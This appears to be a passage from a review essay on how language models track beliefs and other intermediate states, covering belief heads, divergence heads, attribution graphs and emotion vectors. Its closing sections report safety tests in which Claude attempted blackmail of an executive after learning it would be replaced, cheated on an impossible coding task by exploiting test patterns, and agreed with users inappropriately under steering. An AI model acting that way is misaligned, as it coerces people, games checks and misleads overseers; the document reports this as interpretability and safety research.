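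These experiments show that the heads matter for the two kinds of question, but they don't justify calling them "belief heads". The prompt for a belief question names only one place, Los Angeles, so a head that copies an answer from earlier text would be enough to get it right, without using any information about James or the meaning of "believes". Without that head, the model would answer with the fact it learned in training, which would explain why accuracy drops below 50%.

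The other three heads may favour remembered facts over the text in general, which would explain why switching them off helped with belief questions. This would also fit the order of learning, because repeating a word from the text is easier than overruling it. Copying mattered in the small model that Steele and colleagues tested, which handled nested beliefs only when it could copy the answer. A simple test of the heads in *Mechanist* would be a prompt in which James and Mary hold different false beliefs.

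Heads are also less clearly specialised in larger models. In Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B, a single head still stood out for belief questions, but disrupting answers about reality required switching off 25 heads. Wang and colleagues detected the type of question and amplified the matching heads, which raised accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M but by only 3.5 points in Pythia-2.8B. These gains show that the heads are useful for controlling answers, but the gains would be just as likely if the heads were only copying and recalling information.

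### How the accounts fit together

| | Lookback | Slot and router | Belief heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Llama-3-70B, with checks in two others | Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2, at 7 to 14 billion parameters | Pythia and OLMo, at 1 to 7 billion parameters |
| What the model stores as it reads | Ordering IDs, next to each drink | The value, with no mark of belief or reality in the controlling subspace | Not studied |
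| What selects the answer | A pointer at the last token that matches an address in the story | A router at the last token for belief or for reality | One early head for the stated belief, later heads for the fact |
| How the model gets from seeing to believing | A visibility lookback, with an uncertain payload | Shown by changing the text, not located in the model | Not tested |
| Can copying the only stated value succeed? | No, since one swap gives an answer found in neither run | No, in the stories with two values | Yes, on belief questions |

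In both of the first two accounts, the information about Bob's belief is spread over the text, and the model selects from it at the end. Neither account finds a position in the story where the model has already stored "Bob believes beer" as a single fact. The heads in *Mechanist* could be part of the selection, but those experiments don't show which positions the heads attend to or what information they take from them.

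It is less clear whether the router and the pointer are the same thing. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) describe the lookback and the router as two stages of one mechanism in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a companion paper that extends the router to paintings, memories and other contexts. But their paper on belief says only that the router may be close to the pointer, and that showing they are the same would require testing the queries that attention heads compute.

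The router is probably not the pointer of the answer lookback, which encodes "first drink" or "second drink". Steele and colleagues randomised the order of the two clauses, so a component that only encoded "first" would have picked the wrong value about half the time. The router could still be part of the earlier pointer, which identifies whose belief the question is about, or a signal that helps build that pointer.

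To find out, an experimenter could add the router component as before, but restore the original queries in the heads that fetch the answer. If the router works as a pointer, this should largely remove its effect, and copying only the changed queries into an ordinary run should redirect the heads and change the answer. The experimenter could also swap the subspaces the two groups found, using the same model and stories, to test whether they are interchangeable.

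Sahin and colleagues have done the first two steps for a related signal, the direction that shifts attention between an object's old and current locations. Restoring the queries of 26 answer-fetching heads undid 21% of the direction's effect on the answer in false-belief stories and 58% in true-belief stories. Restoring the queries of randomly chosen heads undid 5% and 7%, respectively. Copying the changed queries into an ordinary run reproduced about a third of the effect in both kinds of story. The signal clearly acts partly through these heads, by changing where they attend, but much of its effect must arise in other ways.

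They also point out that two possible answers are too few to distinguish a pointer from a bias towards one answer. Suppose Bob thinks a bottle contains beer, Carla thinks it contains juice, and it actually contains water. A pointer to Carla's belief would pick out juice, but a router that only selects belief over reality couldn't distinguish between beer and juice. The three-character stories that Prakash and colleagues used with Qwen are a step in this direction, but no two characters in them hold conflicting beliefs about the same object.

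### Few templates and mostly right answers

Prakash and colleagues built their restaurant stories from four templates, and Steele and colleagues used three main ones. The names, objects and values vary, but the sentences are nearly the same. When a swap succeeds in all 80 of 80 cases, we can be fairly confident that it would fail in fewer than 4% of similar cases. But that result is weak evidence about stories with subordinate clauses, irrelevant events or a character who changes her mind. The different subspaces in BigToM suggest that even the same method may look different inside the model when the writing changes.

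The results are cleaner than the models' behaviour because the researchers selected what to test. Prakash and colleagues ran their swaps only on questions that the model answered correctly, which excluded few questions for Llama-3-70B. This is a sensible way to study how a model succeeds, but it can't show whether a wrong answer comes from a faulty pointer, a missing address or an entirely different method. Wang and colleagues likewise looked for heads only in models that performed better than chance on the question type.

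Results also depend on how the question is asked. In *Mechanist*, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.8% of belief questions. GPT-5.4 answered only 49.3% correctly on a multiple-choice version. The two tests evidently measure different things, so we can't conclude from these scores that the smaller model understands beliefs better. A circuit that explains success on one test may not explain success on the other.

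### Does the model store Bob's belief?

These experiments give little reason to think that the model stores Bob's belief in the sense of recording "Bob believes the cup contains coffee" when it reads the story. On the lookback account, the model's representation of the word "coffee" includes information about who poured it and into what. The model connects this information with Bob only after it reads that he can observe Carla, and the effect of that sentence doesn't reach the question tokens until about layer 31.

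Steele and colleagues found a similar pattern outside belief stories. In their texts, each of two objects had one colour in reality and another in a painting. They trained probes to decode these colours at a later mention of one of the objects. The probes decoded the mentioned object's colours only 7 to 9 percentage points more accurately than the other object's, and this advantage disappeared after about 16 filler sentences. The models seemed to retrieve the colour from the earlier text when it was needed.

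But a belief can be an intermediate variable even if the model doesn't store it in one place beforehand. At layers 34 to 52, the last token in Llama-3-70B holds a label for one of the drinks. The model works out this label from the character, the container and the rest of the story, and changing it changes the answer in the predicted way. The label therefore meets the definition, although it exists only after someone asks the question and takes the form "the second drink" instead of "coffee". People may do something similar, since most of us would work out what a colleague thinks is in a cup only when asked, using what the colleague saw.

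Yetman's broader test would also require the same variable to guide the model's other answers about Bob, such as what he would tell a customer who asked for tea. Prakash and colleagues asked models only what a character believes is in a container. Steele and colleagues say their sentences don't test whether models use beliefs to predict actions.

In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that assigns blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Swapping one subspace always changed the colour the model reported but never the person it assigned the object to. A different subspace controlled the assignment. If beliefs work the same way, an experimenter could change the belief the model reports for Bob without changing the action it predicts he will take.

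## Whether the belief-tracking mechanism is specific to minds

A model could answer the Sally question by computing something more general than a belief. For example, it might represent Sally's information as out of date and look up the marble's old location. The same steps would work for an old map or a saved copy of a file, neither of which has beliefs. Psychologists faced a similar problem with children, because a child who fails the false-belief task might have trouble with beliefs specifically or with outdated information of any kind.

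### The outdated photograph

The usual control replaces Sally with a camera. Someone photographs the marble in the basket, Anne moves it to the box, and the person taking the test must say where the marble is in the photograph. The answer is still the basket, but nobody in the story has to hold a false belief. *Social cognitive impairment and autism* (Leekam, 2016) describes how autistic children did badly on false-belief tests but excelled on the photograph test, which seemed to support the view that people have a dedicated mental system for reasoning about beliefs.

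Brain imaging uses the same comparison. Adults read both kinds of story in a scanner, and researchers look for areas more active for beliefs than for photographs. *Re-imaging the intentional stance* (2020) found such areas in the medial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain. *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample* (2013) confirmed in 462 adults that activation for belief stories is highly reliable. Some of this activation does not concern beliefs, though. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* (2013) cites a study in which the medial prefrontal cortex responded equally to stories about a person's thoughts and stories about a person's appearance.

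The photograph test is flawed because the photograph isn't false. It correctly shows where the marble was, whereas Sally is wrong about where the marble is now. A signpost is a better match for Sally's belief because it can be wrong about the present, even though it has no mind. For example, a sign for an ice cream van might still point to the lake after the van has gone to the town hall. Leekam reports that children's scores on sign and belief tests are correlated even after controlling for age and photograph scores. Training on one of these two tests can also improve performance on the other, which doesn't happen between photograph and belief tests. Autistic children failed both a nonverbal sign test and the matching belief test.

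*Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* (Arora, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) describes two brain studies that compared stories about signs with stories about beliefs and photographs. Parietal areas on both sides of the brain responded more to beliefs than to photographs, but the right area responded to signs no more than to photographs, while the left responded to signs as much as to beliefs. People may therefore have an area on the right that processes beliefs in particular and one on the left that processes anything that gives a different view of the present.

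### Brain-style comparisons in language models

Two groups have applied the brain-imaging method to language models. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models ten false-belief and ten photograph stories. They picked the 1% of units (individual activations) that differed most between the two kinds of story, set them to zero and tested the models on three sets of questions about beliefs. Accuracy fell no more than when they set random units to zero. Zeroing units picked by comparing hard with easy arithmetic reduced accuracy more.

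In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,400 new stories and included several other comparisons besides photographs. On average, switching off the selected units hurt performance on theory-of-mind questions more than switching off the least responsive units did, but the difference was only 0.06, compared with a total drop of 0.25. The selected units also mattered about as much for entity tracking, which only requires remembering where things are.

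These results give little support for a separate belief module in these models, but the method is crude. It can find units that are unusually active for belief stories, but it would miss a variable that the model stores along a direction shared by many units. As with the deletions in BERT, setting units to zero can also remove unrelated information.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues compared the three kinds of task by swapping the outputs of individual attention heads. In one belief story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck before it moves. In control versions, Alice watches the truck being moved, or the photographer takes the picture after the move. Two other scenarios involve a friend's hair colour and a library book.

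The third task is a short Python program that creates a list `a`, defines `b` from it, and then changes one element of `a`. If the second line is `b = a.copy()`, `b` is a separate list and keeps the old element. If it is `b = a`, `b` is an alias, another name for the same list, so it shows the new element. The copy corresponds to Alice's outdated belief, and the alias corresponds to Alice's belief when she watches the change.

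Sahin and colleagues use "divergence" for a mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world. To find heads that register it, they paired stories that differ in divergence but have the same answer:

- The truck starts on Elm Avenue, and Alice misses its move to Juniper Lane. She would look on Elm Avenue.
- The truck starts on Juniper Lane, and Alice watches it move to Elm Avenue. She would look on Elm Avenue.

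They took one head's output at the last token of the first story and inserted it into the model's run on the second. If the head carries "her information is out of date", this should push the model towards Juniper Lane, the old location in the second story. Juniper Lane is the answer to neither story, as in the best swaps on subtotals and drinks.

Each head's score is

(*L*_new − *L*_old) after the swap − (*L*_new − *L*_old) before the swap,

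where *L*_new is the model's logit for the predicted answer and *L*_old its logit for the original one. (A logit is a model's raw score for a token, and a gain of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) To find heads that carry the answer itself, they also paired stories with the same divergence but different answers.

In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the heads with high scores for divergence were mostly in layers 29 to 35, while those with high scores for the answer were in layers 36 to 46. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.21 across all 1,920 heads. When Sahin and colleagues changed divergence and answer together, each head's score was close to the sum of its two separate scores, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation with just one of the separate scores was 0.81 or 0.72. In Gemma-2-27B, they found the same order of layers and a correlation of 0.99 with the sum.

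The divergence scores were similar across the three tasks, with correlations of 0.87 between beliefs and Python code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. If the heads were specialised for minds, or even for stories, we would not expect the belief scores to correlate more strongly with the code scores than with the photograph scores. The later heads also seem to be general, since their scores on belief stories had a correlation of 0.91 with their scores on stories where the question was simply where something was.

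### Steering a belief with a photograph

The same heads could still carry different signals in each task. To check, Sahin and colleagues used the belief stories to choose 22 divergence heads. For each task, they took the difference between each head's average outputs with and without divergence as a direction. They scaled these directions to the normal difference in the task under test and added them to the heads' outputs. They then measured how far this moved the model's preference towards the other answer, compared with adding random directions.

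On belief stories, directions from the photograph task moved the preference by 23.2 logits, those from the belief task by 20.9 and those from code by 15.6. Reversing the directions reversed the effect. Giving each head another head's direction moved the preference by at most 1 logit. The table shows each effect as a share of the effect of the task's own directions.

| Task under test | Belief directions | Photograph directions | Code directions |
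|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

In the top row, photograph directions worked slightly better than belief directions, even though the researchers had calculated the belief directions from the same stories they tested. This is strong evidence that these heads carry something common to all three tasks. The other rows show that photographs and code each also involve something that directions from the other tasks don't supply. Code directions, for example, have less than a quarter of the full effect on photographs.

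A large shift in logits doesn't always change the answer. In the separate residual-stream experiment, where steering redirected the attention of the answer-fetching heads, adding the direction made the model name the other place in 31% of true-belief stories. Subtracting it did so in only 5% of false-belief stories. The divergence signal influences the answer, but the model evidently relies on other information too.

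### What the divergence heads might register

In the belief and photograph stories, the outdated answer is always the first place mentioned, so the heads might encode position rather than track outdated information. Sahin and colleagues could separate these possibilities only in code, where they moved the relevant element and added irrelevant lists before and after it. Across 144 programs, the similarity of the heads' outputs correlated strongly with whether the program used a copy or an alias (0.85) and only weakly with position (at most 0.21).

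In a harder version, position correlated more strongly with the outputs than copying did. To control for this, a further test used pairs of programs in which the correct answer sat at exactly the same position. Swapping the heads' outputs still had 89% to 99% of its usual effect. This rules out a signal that encodes an exact position, but not one that means "use the earlier of the two values", because the old value still comes before the new one in these programs.

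If a program copies a list and then changes the first element of the original, the copy is out of date as a whole, but its second element is still right. In the harder version, the heads' outputs reflected whether the list was a copy, not whether the element in question had changed. The equivalent for Sally would be a signal that she has missed something, whether or not it affects the marble.

The objection to the photograph test applies here too. Like a photograph, a copied list is outdated without being false, and a programmer may have made the copy to keep the old values. The experiments show that the model treats beliefs like other old versions of the facts, but not whether it would use the same heads for a belief that was wrong from the start. The popcorn story would be a good next test, because Sam believes a misleading label and nothing ever moves, so the belief is false but not out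 of date. If the heads track only outdated information, the model shouldn't use them for Sam's belief.

Sahin and colleagues say that their results leave room for additional computations specific to belief. They swapped heads only at the last token, so such computations could still occur earlier in the text. In the code, `copy` makes it nearly explicit that the lists will differ, but in the belief story the model has to infer from "is unable to see the truck" that Alice doesn't know about the move. This inference could be specific to minds even if a general mechanism then uses its result.

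They also note that they used only three scenarios and two models, and steered only Qwen. They haven't tested nested beliefs, characters who change their minds several times, or the varied stories that Sclar and colleagues generated. Because their own stories have a regular structure, an abstract template could still explain the results.

### Paintings, memories and hypotheticals

In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues looked for the same kind of sharing across other contexts where something differs from reality. A typical text reads, "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Other versions replace the painting with a belief, a dream, a film, yesterday, a possibility or a hypothetical. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called all these contexts "mental spaces" and argued that people build them by a single operation. Formal semanticists treat them separately because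 they follow different logical rules.

Steele and colleagues used DAS to find a subspace that controls the model's answer in one context, then applied it unchanged to the others. The average transfer score, on a 0-to-1 scale like the one in their paper on belief, was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. They had decided beforehand to count a score of 0.7 as a shared mechanism, so Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B only just passed. Subspaces from paintings transferred less well. A subspace trained on the past also worked for the future, changing between 81% and 90% of answers, compared with about 30% for random subspaces.

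Probes could tell groups of contexts apart, such as those about time and those about fiction, but beliefs did not stand out. They were no further from hypotheticals than from the other groups.

This fits what Sahin and colleagues found, but it has a similar weakness. Each text gives only two values, one real and one not, so a subspace that encoded "use the value that isn't real" would work in every context without identifying the painting or the belief. But when the text contained both what Alice used to believe and what she believes now, the two had separate routers, and neither affected the other. The models may well combine a general signal for "not reality" with more specific ones, which only texts with several alternatives can reveal.

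The belief sentences in the main experiment also state the belief outright, so the model doesn't have to infer it. A smaller experiment on Qwen2.5-14B did require inference. A subspace that controlled beliefs derived from what a character saw had almost its full effect (0.996) on colours that the model had to derive for a painting. At least in this model, the result of such an inference also seems to take a form that isn't specific to beliefs.

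None of these texts tests the property that distinguishes beliefs in logic. If the driver is also the tour guide, a photograph of the driver is a photograph of the tour guide. But Julia can believe that the driver is asleep without believing that the tour guide is asleep, because she may not know they are the same person. A mechanism that only chose between old and new values would give the wrong answer about what Julia believes.

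### How much can models learn from word statistics?

A model without a dedicated system for beliefs must get its ability to track them from general learning on text. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues measured how far such learning goes in 41 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one of their stories, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is either away or present. The story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The 192 versions balance which place is mentioned first and which is mentioned last, so a model can't reliably answer correctly by always choosing the first or the last place.

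Fourteen of the models (34%) responded reliably to whether David had seen the move. The best were right 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for 613 human participants. For every model, people's answers were easier to predict from the model's preferences and whether David had seen the move than from the model's preferences alone, so what these models had learned from text could not fully account for human performance.

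Both people and models chose the original place more often after "thinks" than after "goes to get", regardless of what David had seen. The effect in people was in the middle of the range for models. Trott and colleagues suggest that writers often use "thinks" when the thought is doubtful or false, a pattern that a model can learn from text.

Learning from word statistics may not rule out understanding beliefs. A model trained to predict text might do so by computing what David believes, and it would still have learned to do this from word statistics. The study measures how much these models learned, not how they use what they learned. Newer models answer almost all simple belief questions correctly, so the gap with people may also have closed.

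### What develops first during training

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave the same stories to models saved at different points in training. Performance on the belief questions rose above chance only in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, and only late in training. Pythia models of similar size, trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance.

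They also asked OLMo-2-13B about plain facts, such as where the wine was at the end and who had moved it to the fridge. The model generally learned to answer these questions earlier than the belief questions, and answered them better. One would expect this if belief tracking builds on a general ability to follow events, but also if the factual questions are easier.

Two details suggest that the model tracked beliefs only roughly. Late in training, its accuracy suddenly rose on some false-belief stories and suddenly fell on true-belief stories that used "thinks". A general shift towards answering with the original place would produce both changes. The model also made mistakes about Marta, who always knows where the wine is because she moved it. When asked where Marta thinks it is, the model favoured the garage, and did so more strongly when David had missed the move.

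David's ignorance should make no difference to Marta's belief. We would expect this mistake if the model had a signal that someone in the story is out of date but did not clearly link it to that person. Nobody has yet looked for divergence heads in OLMo 2, so this explanation is only a guess. Larger models can do better, since Llama-3-70B links each drink to the character who knows about it.

### Does a general mechanism count as theory of mind?

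If the same heads handle both Alice's belief and a Python list, one could conclude that they do nothing specific to minds and that these models have no theory of mind. On this view, the model keeps track of old and new versions of facts, and we call this "belief" when the old version belongs to a person. Someone who knew how photographs work but didn't know that people have minds could answer the food-truck question in the same way.

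Alternatively, belief tracking in any system may consist of general parts. An accountant uses the same arithmetic for salaries and temperatures, and a result is a salary because of where the numbers came from and how the result is used. Similarly, a general signal could be part of a representation of Alice's belief if the model sets it according to what Alice saw, links it to Alice and uses it to predict what she will do. Children seem to learn about false signs and false beliefs together, which also supports this view.

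The second view of what theory of mind requires seems more plausible to me, but it doesn't follow that the models have a theory of mind. The existing experiments mostly test properties that beliefs share with photographs, such as being out of date. Only a belief would lead Alice to go to Elm Avenue, make her surprised to find the street empty, and change when Bob phones her.

Two experiments could strengthen the case that the models only track versions of facts. Researchers could repeat the head-by-head swaps at the words that describe what Alice can see, where a step specific to minds is most likely to occur. If the heads that matter there also handled cameras and timestamps, little of the mechanism would be specific to minds. Researchers could also compare beliefs with signposts. If photographs, signs and beliefs all relied on the same heads, the mechanism would not distinguish outdated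 representations from false ones, a difference that affects how children respond and shows up in brain activity.

Other experiments could show that the model uses general parts to represent a particular person's belief. The most useful would again use a story in which two characters, Alice and Carla, hold different false beliefs about the same object. If changing the signal for Alice changed only the answers about Alice, the signal would be tied to her. Researchers could then apply Yetman's broader test and check whether the same change affects what the model expects Alice to do, say and feel, most of which have no counterpart in a photograph.

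The training studies with children also suggest a test. Researchers could train a small model on signposts alone and see whether its answers about beliefs improve, then do the same with photographs. If only the signposts helped, the result would match the pattern in children. If both helped, that would suggest the model relies on a simpler ability to find the old version of a fact.

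## Intermediate states in commercial models

Outsiders can't train probes on most commercial models or swap their internal states, because companies rarely give them access to the activations. Much of what we know about the inside of these models comes from Anthropic's work on its own model, Claude. Other researchers can try the same methods on open models, but they can't check the results on Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes recent calls for claims in this field to be reproducible and open to refutation, which is hard under these conditions. But the work on Claude covers poems, coding sessions and long conversations, so it depends less on stories built from templates.

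### Finding Texas between Dallas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Neither the question nor the answer mentions Texas. As with two-hop questions in open models, Claude could reach the answer by looking up the state and then its capital, or by associating Dallas directly with Austin.

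The researchers used an attribution graph, a diagram of which features inside a model influenced which others on the way to a particular answer. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers first built a replacement model whose parts, called features, are easier to interpret. The replacement for Claude's MLPs has 30 million features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The features are trained to reproduce the outputs of the original MLPs with only a few features active at a time. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

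The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt they add a correction for whatever the features miss. They also fix the attention patterns at their values from Claude's own run. The replacement then gives the same output as Claude on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of *s* on *t* = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ.

Here *a*ₛ is the activation of feature *s*, and *w*ₛₜ is the combined weight of the direct connections from *s* to *t*. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and connects with a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it adds 2 to that feature's input. The researchers drop weak connections and group similar features by hand.

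In the graph for Dallas, features for the city activate features for Texas. The Texas features combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from the Dallas features to the features that promote "Austin", so Claude seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues then intervened in Claude itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude output "Sacramento". Features for Georgia changed the output to "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire changed it to "Constantinople". Nobody had trained these features to produce the new answers, so the intervention is less likely to have activated a dormant pathway than one found by distributed alignment search. But "Sacramento" is also the answer to the Oakland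 prompt, so the features may represent the capital as well as the state, as with the countries swapped in Qwen2.5-7B.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

The same study found a variable that concerns Claude's own future output. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green". The planned word therefore affected the words before it, which would not have happened if the feature only promoted the final word.

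Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even in those the graphs capture only part of what the model does. That success rate is good for a method that has to work on any text, but it also means that failing to find a variable is only weak evidence that Claude lacks one.

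A graph may also not always show the right steps. A replacement trained to imitate a model's outputs may reach them in a different way, for example by memorising common cases that the model computes. Corrections can also hide important steps. Because the attention patterns stay fixed, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why an attention head attended to a particular position. In the lookback account of belief tracking, the central step is matching a pointer with an address, which this kind of graph would not explain.

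In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata objects to replacing the network with a second model. Researchers began training these replacements because single neurons seemed hopelessly tangled, but Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence and can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. The essay's strongest evidence comes from image models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early model were easy to interpret, but with ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% are. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, researchers could trace circuits through a model's own neurons without worrying about a replacement's errors.

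Attribution graphs have remained useful for checking other methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the experimenters had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the attribution graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude was still reading the problem, so it had apparently computed the number before it called the tool. When it wrote its answer, it drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own.

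### How Anthropic derived vectors for 171 emotions

The most detailed study of intermediate states in a commercial model concerns emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences the emotion. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If *m*ₑ is the average for emotion *e*, its vector is

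*v*ₑ = *m*ₑ − (average of *m* over all the emotions).

They also removed the directions that accounted for half of the variation in emotionally neutral texts. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Stories about desperate people probably have other things in common besides desperation, such as unpaid bills. The words the "desperate" vector promotes most include "urgent" and "bankrupt". Sofroniew and colleagues accept that their vectors probably still contain some accidental features of the stories.

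Several tests suggest that the vectors respond to more than wording. In one, a user said that they felt great because a dose of Tylenol had taken away their pain, and asked for help getting more. The two prompts differed only in the dose, which was either 1,000 mg or a life-threatening 8,000 mg. The early layers showed no clear difference, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, even though the user expressed no fear. In another test, a user described a marriage as going well or badly and then mentioned an anniversary party in identical words. The difference in the "happy" vector's activation persisted through the description of the party and was large just before Claude's reply. In a test of negation, both "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion activated its vector in early layers, but by the late layers the activation for "not feeling" had fallen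 almost to zero.

The vectors also vary in ways that match how people rate emotions. The main direction of variation among them correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people find each emotion, and the second at 0.66 with how intense they find it. Sofroniew and colleagues rightly treat this only as a sanity check, since a simple analysis of the emotion words might produce the same pattern.

### What steering with emotions changed

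Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector while Claude read an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time over another would be chosen 77% of the time after "blissful" steering and 15% after "hostile" steering. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector had predicted Claude's preferences beforehand.

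These vectors were half as long as a typical activation. Adding a hostility vector this large to the words for making a spreadsheet might lead the model to read the task itself as hostile. That would affect its choice, but it would do so by changing what the model takes the option to be.

Much smaller vectors, a twentieth of the typical length, changed behaviour in two safety tests. In the first, Claude manages a company's email and learns that it will soon be replaced and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. This test used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised that it was being tested. In the second, Claude must write a program that adds up lists of numbers faster than any honest solution could. The test lists mostly follow a regular pattern, so a program that assumes the pattern can pass. The table shows how often Claude attempted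 blackmail in one version of the email test and how often it cheated in the programming test.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, changing the "desperate" vector from strongly negative to strongly positive raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. General disruption can't explain these results, because vectors of the same length had opposite effects. A simple contrast between good and bad moods can't explain them either, since "happy" and "sad" both made blackmail less common. A little anger made blackmail more likely, but a lot led Claude to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

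On the summing task, steering towards "desperate" made Claude cheat without showing desperation in its writing, so the vector does more than add emotional words to the text. Steering away from "calm", however, produced capital letters and outbursts about cheating.

What happens without steering is less clear. Pushing the vector below its normal level reduced blackmail, but this also adds something to the model, as steering towards "calm" does. The "desperate" vector tended to be more active in scenario versions with more blackmail, but there were only six versions and the relationship was imperfect. An interchange intervention would be a better test. Researchers could take the value along the "desperate" vector from a run without blackmail, put it into a run that would otherwise end in blackmail, and see whether Claude still threatens Kyle.

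Emotion vectors also affect how Claude treats people who hold unlikely beliefs. One user claimed to paint events before they happened. Claude normally said this could be coincidence and suggested a way to test it, but it called the paintings a profound gift when the "loving" vector was added. More generally, steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more likely to agree with users inappropriately, while steering away from them made it harsher.

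### Whose emotion is it?

A vector for "afraid" could represent the fear of the user, a character in a story or the assistant that Claude plays. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors represent emotions for all three, depending on whose emotion is relevant at that point in the text. They wrote user messages that called for a reply with a different emotional tone. The vectors' values at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with their values just before the reply. The values just before the reply predicted those during the reply much better (a correlation of 0.87) than the values at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

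Claude represents the current speaker's emotions along one set of directions and the other speaker's emotions along another set, nearly at right angles to the first. Neither set is specific to the assistant, since the team found almost the same directions when they replaced the user and the assistant with two people with ordinary names. When a text described two people with different emotions and later referred back to one of them, the representation of that person's emotion became active again. This resembles the way open models look up a character's belief when a question requires it.

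The team also looked for a lasting emotional state that a probe could read even when a character was hiding an emotion or talking about something else. They trained a probe to choose among 15 emotions, where random guessing would score 6.7%. The probe scored 76% when characters hid their emotion and 39% when they discussed a neutral topic. But when the team ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of its training data. If Claude keeps track of a lasting emotion, it may do so in a nonlinear form or by attending to earlier text.

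This makes it hard to distinguish a state that Claude attributes to someone else from one of Claude's own. When the "desperate" vector becomes active as Claude considers blackmail, it describes the assistant, but the same vector would also represent a desperate character in a novel. The vector affects what the assistant does, which a description of another character need not do. However, it doesn't identify what the assistant is desperate about, so by the criteria for attributing attitudes it falls well short of a belief or desire with a particular content.

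### Functional emotions and feelings

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that are modelled on people experiencing an emotion and produced by internal representations of that emotion. They say this doesn't imply any subjective experience, and that the mechanisms may differ greatly from those in the brain. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter article for general readers, also says the results don't show whether language models feel anything.

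The article defends describing models in psychological terms. It argues that calling the model "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern of activity that affects behaviour, and that refusing to use such words may lead people to miss important behaviour. It proposes monitoring these vectors for early signs of trouble, and warns that training a model not to express emotions might teach it to conceal them. It also reports that the vectors come largely from the first stage of training, on human text, and that later training made "broody" and "gloomy" more active and "enthusiastic" less so.

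"Desperate" seems a fair label for the vector, but it may be too specific, because the experiments don't clearly separate desperation from related ideas, such as urgency or having no good options left. Steering with vectors for a deadline or a trapped animal might increase cheating just as much. The word "emotion" also suggests a lasting state, and the team found no good evidence of one. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a summary by Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, accepts that the vectors influence Claude's output and compares the method to psychiatric monitoring, but cautions that such research may not teach us much about emotions in brains.

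### Translating activations into text

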